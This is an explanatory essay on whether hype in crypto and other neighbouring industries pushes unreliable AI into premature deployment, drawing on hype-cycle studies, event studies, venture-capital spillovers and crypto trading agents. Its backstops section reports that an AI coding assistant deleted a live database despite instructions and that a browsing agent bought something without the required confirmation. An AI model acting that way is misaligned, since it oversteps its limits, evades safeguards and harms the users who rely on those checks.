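# How hype in adjacent industries drives the premature deployment of unreliable AI

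## What is a hype cycle, and when is a deployment premature?

Premature deployment means putting a technology to use before it is reliable enough for the work. A common explanation is hype, optimistic talk that overstates what the technology can do. Investors and the press had enormous hopes for railways in the nineteenth century, for internet companies in the 1990s, and more recently for crypto, driverless cars and AI. Crypto and driverless cars are adjacent to AI, meaning that they share investors, workers, equipment or sales pitches with it, so excitement about one industry may spread to another.

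The proposed causal chain starts when people repeat a simple story about why a technology will make money or change society. Investors then fund the companies that fit the story. Those companies release products early because their next funding depends on having something to show. Some of the products fail in use, and the public and governments respond with anger, lawsuits or new laws.

Events that merely happen in this order would not establish the claim. Each link needs evidence of its own:

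- For the story, dated promises set beside what the product could do on that date. A forecast that turned out wrong is not enough, since honest forecasts miss too.
- For the money, funding that follows the story and arrives before revenue or a working product. It would help to find similar companies that raised more once they took up the fashionable label.
- For early release, launch dates that track funding rounds or rivals' launches and ignore test results. Internal warnings that managers overrode would be better still. A company with plenty of money that held its product back counts against the claim.
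- For failure, harm that came from a weakness which testing had found, or would have found. Misuse and plain bad luck don't count.
- For reaction, laws or bans whose sponsors point to the failures. A law that was already in draft is evidence of some other cause.

A chain is less likely to hold than any one of its links. If each of five links held independently in four out of five booms, all five would hold in only about one boom in three.

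Much of the money in the recent booms is venture capital, which investors put into young companies in return for shares. They usually invest in rounds, and a company has to show progress to raise the next one.

### Gartner's curve

A hype cycle is a rise in expectations about a technology beyond what it can do, followed by disappointment and sometimes recovery. The best-known version is a curve introduced in 1995 by Gartner, a firm that advises companies on buying technology. The vertical axis shows a technology's visibility, and the horizontal axis shows its maturity. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003), Gartner's own guide, describes each stage and what investors tend to do during it.

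The curve starts at a "technology trigger", which may be a breakthrough, a public demonstration or just a press release. At this stage, usually only laboratory prototypes exist. Press coverage then climbs towards the "peak of inflated expectations". The first products come out during this climb and are expensive and hard to use. Linden and Fenn call this a good moment for venture capitalists to invest, before valuations peak. At the peak, startups crowd into the market and the early investors may want to sell.

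Then buyers push the first products to their limits and expose their flaws. Some trials fail in public, vendors merge or close, and the technology drops into the "trough of disillusionment". The surviving vendors use what they learned from the trials to improve their products, which begins the "slope of enlightenment". At the start of this stage, often far fewer than 5 percent of potential users have adopted the technology. The "plateau of productivity" begins at around 30 percent adoption, when cautious buyers start to buy.

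Linden and Fenn put the height of the hype at a time when almost nobody has adopted the technology and its products, if there are any, perform poorly. That fits the idea that investment comes before reliability. But they also observe that most companies at this stage look into the technology and take no action. Heavy talk about a technology therefore doesn't show that it is widely used, and anyone who blames hype for premature deployment has to show that the product reached users.

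*Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) explains that the hype cycle combines two older curves: a bell curve of excitement, which rises quickly and falls away, and an S-curve of technical maturity, which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. The excitement produces the early peak, the gap between fading excitement and slow progress produces the trough, and the maturing technology produces the second climb. If the technology matures quickly, there is no gap and so no trough. If it never matures, there is no recovery after the trough. Gartner's chart shows a recovery because the S-curve assumes that the technology will mature.

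### How many technologies follow it

Linden and Fenn wrote that most technologies would "inevitably" pass through overenthusiasm and disillusionment. The people who have checked mostly disagree.

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, tracked the 46 technologies in Gartner's hype cycle reports on energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009. For three of them (tidal power, solar panels and a method of turning coal into gas before burning it), they compared Gartner's placements with the number of news articles and online searches. They concluded that they "must strongly criticize" the approach, and urged Gartner to base it on a mathematical model. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, also looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own data and reported mismatches. Martin Steinert co-wrote both papers, so the second is not a fully independent check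 on the first.

The broadest count comes from *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (*The Economist*, 2024), which traced technologies through decades of Gartner's charts. It estimated that perhaps a fifth go from innovation through excitement and gloom to wide adoption, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never climb out. If both figures refer to the same set of technologies, about half entered the trough. Railways and the internet fit the curve well. Cloud computing and social media grew without a comparable crash, while carbon nanotubes fell out of favour after a period of excitement and have not recovered.

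*The Economist* was extending work by the investor Michael Mullany, who went through every Gartner chart of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016. *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* repeats his conclusion that the median technology does not follow the curve. Mullany thinks people believe otherwise because they remember the past as tidier than it was. That seems right, because the technologies we see around us are the ones that recovered.

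*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025), by contrast, credits a study of 151 technologies with showing that most of them go through all five stages. The abstract of that study, *Picking the ICT technology winners* (Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen, 2020), describes six ways of ranking technologies by their positions on Gartner's charts but doesn't give the number that completed the curve, so it offers little support for "most". *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) provides better but narrow support. It found a pattern roughly resembling the hype cycle in research on one display technology, organic LEDs, but also reports that researchers had had little success in confirming Gartner's model.

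None of this evidence is very good. Mullany and *The Economist* both relied on Gartner's placements, which Gartner's analysts settle by consensus. According to Linden and Fenn, the analysts go mainly by the level of hype on the early part of the curve and give maturity more weight later. Counts based on those placements therefore compare positions that weren't judged by the same standard.

The curve is still useful for describing the early years of some technologies. It names a sequence that did occur with railways and the internet, and the claim that hype drives premature deployment needs only the first half of that sequence, up to the failures. But the curve is a weak forecasting tool. Linden and Fenn allow anything from two years to two decades for a technology to complete it. They also let "fast-track" technologies skip the peak and trough, "phoenix" technologies repeat the cycle, and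 others fail before the plateau. With that many exceptions, almost any history fits, and a company in the trough cannot tell from the chart whether it is among the four in ten that recover.

AI shows the difficulty. In August 2024, Gartner (2024) announced that generative AI, which produces text and images, was past its peak. *The Economist* used its count that same month to warn that AI might fade, but AI use has grown a great deal since. By 2026 the excitement had a new label, AI agents, which Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* puts at the peak. It reports that 17 percent of surveyed organisations had deployed them and more than 60 percent expected to within two years.

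An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a browser, a database or a payment account, to carry out tasks with several steps. A chatbot can tell a customer how to get a refund, while an agent can issue the refund.

Earlier software, also called agents, was hyped in the 1990s. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen quote a 1996 survey whose author warned that companies ignoring these agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Three years later the same author conceded that expectations had been too high. Linden and Fenn listed "intelligent agents" among their phoenixes in 2003. As Pitkäranta and Hyvönen point out, this history doesn't prove that today's agents will disappoint too, since neural networks also disappointed people several times before they worked.

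### Hype without a bubble, and the reverse

*How media hype affects our physics teaching* (2023) defines hype as optimistic coverage meant to excite people, usually non-experts. It places hype on a spectrum from uncertain but well-founded predictions to absurdities, so hype need not be false. Whether a deployment is premature depends on how far the product falls short of expectations at the time.

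A bubble is a period when asset prices rise well above what later earnings justify, and then fall. Hype and bubbles often occur together, as they did with railway and dot-com shares, but either can occur alone. For example, researchers had high hopes for AI in the 1960s, when the public could buy hardly any shares in it. American house prices rose far too high in the 2000s, although no new technology was driving the increase.

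The distinction affects what counts as evidence. A share-price crash does not show that anyone released a bad product, and expectations can be inflated even when prices are steady. Young companies' shares mostly don't trade on a public market, so venture capital can fund these companies on inflated expectations for years before any public price reflects them.

### Capability, reliability and backstops

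Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time, and developers usually report it as an average success rate. Reliability is how consistently the system works, how well it withstands small changes, how predictably it fails and how bad its failures are. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes these four parts from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long treated them separately from average performance.

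New York City's government chatbot could answer business owners' questions, but some of what it advised was illegal. An owner can't easily tell from a fluent answer whether the advice is sound. The owner might also get a different answer after rewording the question, and an average score wouldn't reveal either problem.

To measure consistency, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and take the share of runs that succeed, *p*. They then compute (2*p* − 1)² and average it over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two booking assistants can therefore both succeed 80 percent of the time but differ in consistency. If one always handles eight kinds of request correctly and always fails at two others, it scores 1. If the other succeeds 80 percent of the time at every kind of request, it scores 0.36. They are equally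 capable, but customers can learn what not to ask the first assistant, while they have to check every booking the second one makes.

The severity of failures should be assessed separately. Rabanser and colleagues leave it out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1 percent would look good on average.

How reliable a system needs to be depends on how much harm a failure would do. The American aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, a standard nobody would apply to a program that recommends films. The answer also depends on backstops, which are people or mechanisms that catch a system's errors before they do harm. If an agent makes a mistake in one task out of a hundred, it makes 100 mistakes over 10,000 tasks. If a reviewer catches nine in ten of them, ten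 still get through, which may be tolerable in draft emails but not in drug doses.

A deployment is premature when a system's tested reliability is too low, given the consequences of its failures and the checks in place. An early release is not necessarily premature, because vendors find the faults they need to fix by testing a rough product in a small trial, with someone watching and little at stake.

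Backstops can be weaker than they look. Rabanser and colleagues cite the coding company Replit, whose AI assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A permission setting that blocked deletion would have been a backstop, but an instruction is not, because it relies on the same system that might fail. Rabanser and colleagues also cite OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, which got past an existing backstop when it made a purchase without the required user confirmation.

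Whether a deployment was premature has to be judged by what people knew at the time of release. Suppose a maker's own tests indicate a 5 percent chance that its system will cause a disaster within a year. The release will look sound in nineteen cases out of twenty, but the decision is equally reckless whether or not a disaster follows. An airliner that meets its safety target may still crash, and the crash alone does not show that the airline flew it too soon. Judging by outcomes also skews the historical record, since journalists report disasters but rarely hear about lucky escapes.

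"What people knew" has to include what they would have learned from ordinary testing. Otherwise a company could avoid the charge of premature deployment by not testing.

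## Does money follow a story before there is a working product?

Sometimes it does. The clearest cases are companies whose share prices jumped when they took a fashionable name or announced a vague plan. But several famous booms formed around products that already worked, and investors took it on trust that somebody would profit from them.

### How a story spreads

Shiller (2017), in *Narrative Economics*, treats popular stories as epidemics. Shiller, an economist at Yale, borrowed a model of infectious disease that Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927. It divides a fixed population into three groups: S people who have yet to catch the story, I people who are spreading it, and R people who have lost interest. The number of spreaders changes at the rate

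dI/dt = cSI − rI

where t is time, c is the contagion rate and r is the recovery rate. Every meeting between a spreader and a newcomer is a chance to pass the story on. There are S × I possible pairs, and multiplying by c gives the number of new spreaders per unit of time. Meanwhile, existing spreaders forget the story or tire of it at the rate r.

Dividing by I shows that the number of spreaders grows when cS is greater than r, meaning that each spreader recruits people faster than spreaders drop out. As the story gets around, S shrinks until cS falls below r.

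Shiller's example has 100 people, one of whom is a spreader, with c = 0.005 and r = 0.05. At the start, cS is about 0.5, ten times r, so the number of spreaders grows. It peaks when only ten people have yet to catch the story, which eventually reaches almost everyone. If c were a tenth as large, cS would start just below r and the story would die out.

Both rates stay constant as the story rises and falls, so a story can fade without anyone refuting it, and falling excitement about a technology need not mean that the product has disappointed its users. The equation also has no term for whether the story is true. In a given population, the story's final reach depends on the ratio of c to r, so Shiller warns against treating an idea's lasting influence as a sign that it is correct.

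Shiller's examples include the Laffer curve, a diagram used to argue that a tax cut can raise revenue. The economist Arthur Laffer supposedly drew it on a restaurant napkin in 1974, but it became famous only when the journalist Jude Wanniski published the anecdote in 1978. It was a good anecdote, but Wanniski gave no data on whether American taxes were high enough for the argument to apply. Newspaper mentions of the curve peaked in 1981 and then declined for years.

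A hump-shaped graph is weak evidence for the model, since almost any fashion produces one. Shiller also concedes that no controlled experiment has shown that stories cause booms and slumps, and that booms and slumps may instead cause the stories. Rising share prices, for example, make a good story. To tell which causes which, researchers need cases in which the story changes suddenly while the business stays the same.

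### Paying for a name

A company that changes its name comes close to that. Researchers can run an event study, which compares the return on the company's shares around the announcement with the return they would have expected given how the wider market moved. The difference is the abnormal return.

Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, studied companies that switched to internet-style names, such as those ending in ".com", during the dot-com boom. Their stocks had an abnormal return of about 74 percent over the ten days around the announcement, and the return was similar however much business a company did on the internet. The researchers found no later reversal, but the name changes they studied were from 1998 and 1999, so this may only mean that the boom was still running.

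Blockchain, the shared record of transactions on which Bitcoin runs, provided another test. In *Riding the Blockchain Mania* (2019), Cheng, De Franco and colleagues searched the 8-K forms that American listed companies file to report important events. Between January 2009 and June 2018, 224 companies filed 736 forms that mentioned blockchain, bitcoin or cryptocurrency. The researchers had the data they needed for 82 of these companies. They used each company's first such filing to classify it as "existing" if it had a track record in blockchain or a significant commitment to it, and "speculative" if it had neither.

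The speculative companies' shares rose in the seven-day window around the filing and lost most of the gain within 30 days. The existing companies' shares barely moved. First filings surged in the last quarter of 2017, along with the price of Bitcoin, and investors reacted more strongly when Bitcoin was doing well. *Riding the Mania of Blockchain*, the researchers' own summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, suggests that many people wanted blockchain shares and few companies offered any, so buyers bid up whatever was available.

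In *Blockchain Speculation or Value Creation?*, Autore, Clarke and Jiang (2021) found that share prices initially rose by about 13 percent on average after the first public news that a company was investing in blockchain, then fell back over the next three months. The initial gains were larger, with little or no reversal, when the investment was at an advanced stage or later appeared in the company's accounts. *I am a blockchain too* (2020) found an average abnormal return of about 5 percent on the day of the announcement across 713 announcements worldwide. In that sample, returns were higher for speculative announcements than for substantial ones.

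These studies disagree about which companies gained most. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, because a formal filing can repeat what investors already know. Cheng and colleagues offer that explanation for the flat response to established blockchain businesses. Autore and colleagues also judge credibility in hindsight, using accounts that companies had not yet published when investors bought on the day of the news.

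Still, each study found that shares rose on average after at least some kinds of blockchain news. The reversals suggest that much of the rise was a mistake, because real news about future profits should have had a lasting effect. Some of the reversal may reflect Bitcoin's fall, since many announcements came near its peak in December 2017. *I am a blockchain too* proposes that investors used Bitcoin's price to judge blockchain's prospects, though it allows that another factor could have moved both Bitcoin and the shares.

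A company can raise money from a higher share price only by selling new shares or borrowing, and the event studies did not measure whether companies did either. They therefore support only part of the claim that funding follows the story.

### Long Blockchain and Allbirds

Long Island Iced Tea, a small American drinks company, renamed itself Long Blockchain in December 2017. *Allbirds ditches sneaker business to pivot to AI compute* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that its shares closed up more than 180 percent. *From wool sneakers to GPUs* (Wahba, 2026) puts the rise at 500 percent, which may be based on the highest price during the day. The Nasdaq stock exchange delisted the shares within months.

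Allbirds, which made wool shoes, went public in 2021 at a valuation of $4.1 billion. By April 2026 it had agreed to sell the shoe business for $39 million. On 15 April it announced that it would become NewBird AI, buy graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models) and rent them out. As Wahba points out, the company had never offered an AI product and had no data centre experience or team for buying GPUs. The shares rose 582 percent in one session and lost most of the gain within weeks (Constantin, 2026, *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot*).

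The company announced $50 million of financing together with the new plan, and by June it had doubled the amount to $100 million. It had arranged the first $50 million before the announcement, so that money cannot have been a response to the jump in the share price.

On 17 June the company changed its name again, to Smartbird, and appointed Nadia Carlsten as chief executive. Carlsten had run the Danish Centre for AI Innovation, where she launched Denmark's first AI supercomputer. *AIbirds Was Sitting Right There* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes her prediction that "in a few months, people won't even remember the shoes." The shares rose more than 50 percent on the morning of 17 June before falling back. Some of that rise could reflect Carlsten's experience in the business, but Smartbird still had no customers and had built no infrastructure.

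Allbirds had a more definite plan than Long Blockchain, which promised to explore and invest in "opportunities" related to blockchain. Renting out GPUs is an established business, and a company with enough money can buy the equipment. A shareholder might reasonably have valued $50 million of chips above a failed shoe brand, which could justify some increase in the share price, but hardly one that mostly disappeared within weeks.

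Allbirds is good evidence that money can arrive before a product, but it is no evidence of premature deployment, because the company had nothing to deploy. The event studies don't show premature deployment either, since they measured what investors paid for words and did not examine the products. Companies with only a vague plan may never release anything. Connecting the money to bad products would require following companies that did release something, and comparing the failures of those that had raised money on the fashionable label with those that hadn't.

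### False claims of using AI

American authorities have brought cases against companies that falsely told investors or customers they were using AI. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the country's financial markets, announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false statements about their use of AI. The firms paid $400,000 in total.

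The shopping app Nate is a closer parallel to AI agents, because it promised to complete purchases on other companies' websites automatically. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with defrauding investors. They alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI did the buying, when workers in the Philippines were doing it by hand and the automation rate was effectively zero.

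If the allegations are true, investors paid for a shopping agent that did not exist, but people were secretly placing the orders, so customers were not exposed to an unreliable AI's errors. Cases like this are weak evidence of how common exaggeration is, because prosecutors need a claim they can prove false, and most hype consists of predictions.

### What turns a story into a bubble

Many exciting technologies never have a bubble, and a theory based only on famous crashes cannot explain why. Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), therefore studied 58 major innovations from between 1850 and 1970, including many that attracted no speculation. They identify four conditions that make a bubble more likely:

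- Uncertainty about how companies will make money from the technology, and which of them will.
- "Pure-play" companies, whose fortunes depend closely on the technology and whose shares investors can trade.
- A story that leads many investors to expect the same success.
- Novice investors, who are more likely to buy what they have heard about and think they understand.

They do not consider any of the four strictly necessary, or all four together sufficient. In one of their examples, money followed a dramatic event. After Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic in 1927, 127 aviation companies sold shares to the public for the first time. His flight showed that a plane could make the crossing, but not that planes were reliable enough for a passenger airline.

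Their comparison of Cleveland and London separates the effect of the story from the effect of the market. Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland with twelve electric arc lamps in 1879. Wealthy local investors connected to Brush funded his company and mostly held on to their shares. Perhaps forty dubious lighting ventures also tried to raise money in the city, apparently without much success.

Entrepreneurs brought the same lighting system to London, where small investors could buy shares on the stock exchange and had up to two weeks to pay. British electrical companies registered £9 million of authorised capital in the first five months of 1882. That May, the British Brush company's shares lost £600,000 in value in three days of trading. People marvelled at the lamps in both cities, so the story alone cannot explain why only London had a bubble.

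This theory is partly circular. Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a "bubble" only if many novices entered the market and an identifiable story circulated, so every bubble meets those two conditions by definition. The theory is more informative for predicting booms and busts, which they define by prices alone.

Investors can also wait until well after a product works. In 1879, three years after Alexander Graham Bell demonstrated the telephone, they would pay only $50 for Bell shares with a face value of $100. Within months, Goldfarb and Kirsch recount, some paid $600, because the telegraph company Western Union had agreed to stay out of the telephone business, which removed the legal and commercial threat that had held investors back. Insulin transformed the treatment of sick children, yet Goldfarb and Kirsch found no speculation in it.

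A bubble can also form around a product that works. The online toy shop eToys had revenues of $30 million in 1999, about what the Toys "R" Us chain sold in a single day. In February 2000 investors valued eToys at $7.7 billion, 35 percent more than Toys "R" Us, which was profitable. People could buy toys from eToys, and Brush's lamps lit the streets. But eToys was deliberately losing money to attract customers, and the lighting companies had no electricity meters for billing theirs.

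*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) offers a rival explanation that doesn't require anyone to be foolish. Uncertainty can make a share more valuable, because very fast growth adds more to a company's future profits than slow growth takes away. Suppose profits are equally likely to grow at 0 or 20 percent a year for ten years. On average, they will end up 3.6 times as large, compared with 2.6 times if growth were certain to be 10 percent.

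In their model, investors first learn about a technology while it is still small. If it fails at that stage, the rest of the economy is barely affected, and people who own many different shares lose little. Good results raise the share price. But as the technology spreads, a setback would also hurt most of the other companies they own. Investors then want a higher return for that risk, so they pay less for the shares. Prices can therefore fall because the technology is succeeding. Afterwards, the pattern looks like an obvious bubble, partly because historians study the technologies that went on to change the economy. Investors could not have known in advance which ones would.

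Goldfarb and Kirsch reply that such rational accounts don't explain why booms are more likely when novices are buying. The blockchain filings are also hard to explain as rational learning, because it is unclear what investors could have learned about a technology from a company with no record in it, or why most of that learning would have faded within 30 days. Rational learning better explains share prices across a whole industry than those of a renamed drinks company.

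In both accounts, investors provide money before there is proof. Someone has to fund experiments with unknown outcomes, and many sensible ones will fail. Early funding is therefore weak evidence of hype unless the story also went well beyond what people could have known at the time.

### AI investment in 2026

Much of the AI industry already has working products and paying customers. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) gives investment and revenue figures collected in May. Private investment in American AI companies reached $285.9 billion in 2025. A Goldman Sachs model implies that AI-related capital spending, on things such as chips and data centres, will be about $765 billion in 2026 and rise to about $1.6 trillion a year by 2031. Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, reported revenue of $81.6 billion for one quarter, including $75.2 billion from data centres.

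These numbers overlap, because one company's investment is another's revenue. Nvidia's sales are strong evidence that its chips work and that companies want them. Whether those companies recover the cost depends on how much their own customers will pay for AI. Wang and Chen find that spending has grown faster than revenue in some parts of the industry.

Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in places. The largest infrastructure suppliers have high profit margins and real sales behind their share prices. Wang and Chen see more danger in highly valued private companies that develop AI models, in applications with thin profits, and in speculative data-centre projects. Goldfarb and Kirsch describe a similar uncertainty, in which a technology is plainly useful but nobody knows whether the profits will go to chip makers, model developers or application sellers.

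By November many professional investors had doubts about the spending. *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it* (Stringham, 2026) cites a Bank of America survey of fund managers in which the share who said companies were overinvesting in AI exceeded the share who said they were underinvesting by a record 38 percentage points. In the same survey, 52 percent expected at least one of the biggest builders of AI infrastructure to announce cutbacks within six months. A fund manager could hold both views and still think that AI works very well, since a useful data centre can cost more than it earns.

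Stringham, a consultant who helps medium-sized companies adopt AI, says professional firms that once had junior staff spend up to a week sorting a new client's documents can now do it in less than a day. But Stringham also sees too many AI budgets based on press releases and the fear of falling behind. Stringham has an interest in this diagnosis, because the consultant's firm sells the planning these companies lack. If Stringham is right, customers as well as investors are spending money because of the story. Customers' spending can lead more directly to premature deployment, because a customer who buys an AI system can put it to work without first checking that it is reliable enough for the job.

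## How does a boom in one industry reach another?

A boom can spread through investors who fund both industries, workers who move between them, equipment that suits both, and products that combine the two. Crypto and AI are linked in all four ways.

### Shared investors

The most careful evidence on investors comes from the dot-com crash, when many venture capital firms held failing internet companies alongside businesses in unrelated fields such as medicine. In *Propagation of Financial Shocks*, Townsend (2015) examined whether those other businesses suffered because they shared investors with the internet companies.

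In theory, they could have suffered or benefited. Suppose a venture firm has a single fund, must invest all of it, and backs one medical company and one internet company. In the model that accompanies the study, investing *x* dollars in a company of quality θ pays θ√*x*, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The firm earns the most if the medical company's share of the fund is

θₘ² / (θₘ² + θᵢ²)

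where θₘ is the quality of the medical company and θᵢ that of the internet company. If they are equally good, each gets half. If the internet company's quality then halves, the medical company's share rises to 80 percent, although its own prospects are no better than before.

The effect can reverse if the firm also has to raise a new fund. Its backers look at how its current companies are doing, and they may commit less if the internet company is failing. If the firm expects a smaller new fund, it keeps more of its existing money for future investments, which may leave less for the medical company. The outcome depends on how strongly the backers react to bad results.

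Townsend used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much two groups changed over the same period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 percent of companies with internet-heavy investors raise another round before the crash and 35 percent do afterwards, a fall of 25 points. Among companies with other investors, the share falls from 58 to 48 percent, or 10 points. The difference between the two falls, 15 points, is the estimated effect of having internet-heavy investors. Subtracting removes the effect of anything that hit both groups equally, such as a recession. The estimate is correct only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

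Townsend found that the harmful effect was stronger. Among companies outside information technology, the chance of raising more money after the crash fell significantly more for those whose investors also held internet companies. Investors with many internet holdings might have picked weaker companies, so he also compared venture investors in the same company. Those with more internet holdings were significantly less likely to take part in later rounds, which the company's quality cannot explain. The main result also remained when he left out companies whose descriptions contained words such as "online" or "software".

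So trouble can pass between industries that have little in common except an investor. The study is weaker evidence about booms, because high returns in one sector might enlarge a venture firm's next fund and leave more for other sectors, but a booming sector can also draw money away from its neighbours. Like the event studies of name changes, the study didn't examine the companies' products.

### Crypto funds turn to AI

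The recent move from crypto to AI looks more like the single-fund example, in which money leaves a disappointing sector for a healthier one. Paradigm, a venture firm founded in 2018 to invest in crypto, changed the wording on its website in 2023. The firm denied that it was moving away from crypto, but Fortune (2023) quoted a founder backed by Paradigm who found the change "weird". In July 2026, Paradigm's *Announcing Our Fourth Fund* (2026) said that a new $1.2 billion fund would invest "first in crypto, and now across AI, robotics, and other frontiers". A month earlier, Framework Ventures had raised $400 million to invest in what Fortune (2026) called a "sweeping" category that includes crypto, AI, robotics and energy.

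Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a large venture firm and the best-known crypto investor, followed in October. It had run a separate crypto business since 2018. Chris Dixon, who founded that business, announced in *a16z Frontier* (2026) that it was being renamed a16z Frontier and that its new fund would also invest outside crypto. Five months earlier, according to Huxiu's *a16z“杀死”Crypto* (2026), a spokesperson had said the fund was devoted entirely to crypto founders. The fund had raised $2.2 billion, less than half the $4.5 billion raised by its 2022 predecessor.

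Crypto's poor results probably contributed. Weiss (2026), in *Top crypto VCs like Paradigm and a16z see portfolio values shrink*, found that the assets of a16z's crypto funds fell almost 40 percent in 2025, to $9.5 billion, while the parent firm's assets passed $100 billion. Part of the fall occurred because a16z had started returning money to the funds' backers.

*Why crypto VCs are expanding beyond crypto* (Khatri, 2026) reports several explanations from fund managers. Thomas Klocanas of Strobe Ventures said that many funds from 2021 and 2022 were too large to invest in crypto alone, because too few crypto deals were good enough. That is close to Townsend's single-fund case, in which a fund has money it must invest. Rajiv Patel-O'Connor of Framework said that founders the firm had backed were moving into neighbouring fields. Ray Hindi of L1D, which remains a crypto investor, said that wealthy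 individuals and families were often more interested in "hot trends", whereas pension funds would still commit money to crypto alone.

Hindi also thought it "very unlikely" that crypto specialists could compete with general venture firms outside crypto. If that's right, they may fund AI products they can't judge well, though Hindi has a reason to disparage rivals who are changing course. Other firms kept their focus on crypto, including Dragonfly, which raised $650 million in 2026.

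### Where the 40 percent figure comes from

According to a widely repeated statistic, 40 cents of every venture dollar invested in crypto in 2025 went to companies combining crypto with AI, up from 18 cents in 2024. PYMNTS's *Venture Capital Gravitates to Crypto-AI Combo Projects* took the statistic from the news site CoinDesk, which quoted the research arm of the crypto exchange Binance, which cited Silicon Valley Bank. The bank's outlook for 2026 uses data from PitchBook, a company that tracks private investment.

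Silicon Valley Bank's (SVB) original claim was broader than later versions of it. SVB counted money going to crypto companies that were "also building AI products", which it identified by whether PitchBook had put a deal in both the crypto and AI categories. PYMNTS described them as companies whose products merge AI and crypto. A crypto exchange with an AI customer-service tool might meet SVB's description without offering a product that merges the two.

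SVB also reports that investors put $7.9 billion into American crypto companies in 2025, 44 percent more than in 2024. If the 18 and 40 percent shares apply to those totals, companies in both categories received about $1 billion in 2024 and $3.2 billion in 2025, and account for roughly nine-tenths of the growth in crypto venture funding. However, the number of deals fell by a third while the typical deal grew, so a few large investments could have raised the share substantially.

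The figure can't show which industry influenced the other. Crypto companies may have added AI because it helped them raise money, much as drinks and shoe companies changed their names. Or AI companies may have added crypto payments because their customers wanted them. SVB, which has more than 500 blockchain clients, treats the trend as a sign of progress.

### Workers

The evidence on workers comes mainly from a16z's annual report on crypto. According to the report, about 1,000 people had left crypto for AI startups since November 2022, and the same number had joined crypto from other industries (Garcia, 2025, *Crypto lost 1,000 jobs to AI since ChatGPT launched*).

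Digital Watch's *Crypto hiring snaps back as AI cools* gives a different account of the same data. It reports that more than 12,000 roles came from the technology industry and 6,000 from finance and consulting, and that crypto gained 1,000 after departures. On these figures, the thousand people who went to AI startups were a small part of the movement in and out of crypto.

It is also hard to say why they left. ChatGPT came out within a month of the collapse of FTX, a large crypto exchange, as a partner at a16z pointed out to Garcia. Some of the thousand may have been escaping crypto's troubles and would have taken any good job. The count of job changes also doesn't show whether people brought crypto's ways of launching products with them. A few founders could matter more than hundreds of ordinary employees, but a16z's total doesn't count them separately.

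### From mining to AI data centres

CoreWeave, an American company that now rents out GPUs, started as a crypto miner (Negi, 2026, *How CoreWeave Went From Crypto Mining to an AI Giant*). Crypto miners earn new coins by running the calculations behind some blockchains. GPUs were good at mining Ethereum, then the second-largest cryptocurrency, and they are also good at running AI models. Ethereum stopped using miners in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out.

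Bitcoin miners have less to reuse, because their chips can do little except mine. But they own sites with cooling and a connection to the power grid, which AI companies may otherwise wait years for. *What Is the Point of the Neoclouds?* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes how Amazon's cloud business asked a Mississippi utility in April 2023 for power within about 20 months, when the wait for transformers was 48 months.

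CoreWeave grew far beyond its origins as a miner, but at great expense. In early 2023, executives at the investment company Blackstone were debating whether to provide billions of dollars to what The Information's *How CoreWeave’s Debt Binge Brought a Perilous Moment of Reckoning* calls a little-known data-centre developer. By March 2025, CoreWeave was preparing to go public at a valuation of about $35 billion. Zitron (2025), in *CoreWeave Is A Time Bomb*, called the planned listing arguably the first major one of a generative AI bubble.

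In a later quarter, CoreWeave took in $2.575 billion and made an operating loss of $49 million, according to Cape Fear Advisors' analysis of its accounts. That loss excludes the $640 million it paid in interest, about 25% of its revenue. Amazon's cloud business, which sells a similar service, made an operating profit of 39 cents on each dollar of sales in the same three months.

By October 2026, investors were worried enough about CoreWeave's debts to ask what would happen if it failed. MacroBusiness' *CoreWeave* (2026) predicts that the company's data centres would keep running. If that is right, shareholders could lose everything with little disruption to customers.

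Cryptocurrency mining gave AI some useful equipment and a few companies that knew how to run it. That doesn't mean mining made AI products less reliable, since a GPU does the same calculations whatever its owner used it for before. An indebted company might cut its prices to keep its machines busy, which would make it cheaper to launch a hasty product, but this is a guess. Cheaper computing would also make it easier to test products properly.

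### Agents with tokens and wallets

Some products belong to both industries. From late 2024, crypto developers released AI agents together with tokens, digital assets that people can trade on a blockchain. Many of the agents supposedly traded cryptocurrencies on their own, using a shared fund called a treasury. Buyers of a token were betting on the agent's popularity and did not necessarily have a claim on its treasury.

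Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, examined what these projects had delivered. They picked ten investment agents from a list of more than 1,900 AI-branded crypto projects, favouring large agents of different kinds. Only three traded with pooled money. Two followed passive strategies, such as moving deposits to earn interest, and the other five gave advice or simulated trades. Even when an agent's transactions were public, they couldn't tell whether the software or a person had started each trade.

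The developers had modest views of the technology. The team behind ElizaOS, a popular toolkit for building trading agents, told the researchers that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "cannot trade well" without human insight. More than 17,000 agents had launched on another platform, Virtuals, by September 2025, and its team said that few could do advanced trading. These interviews don't show what either team believed when the first agents came out.

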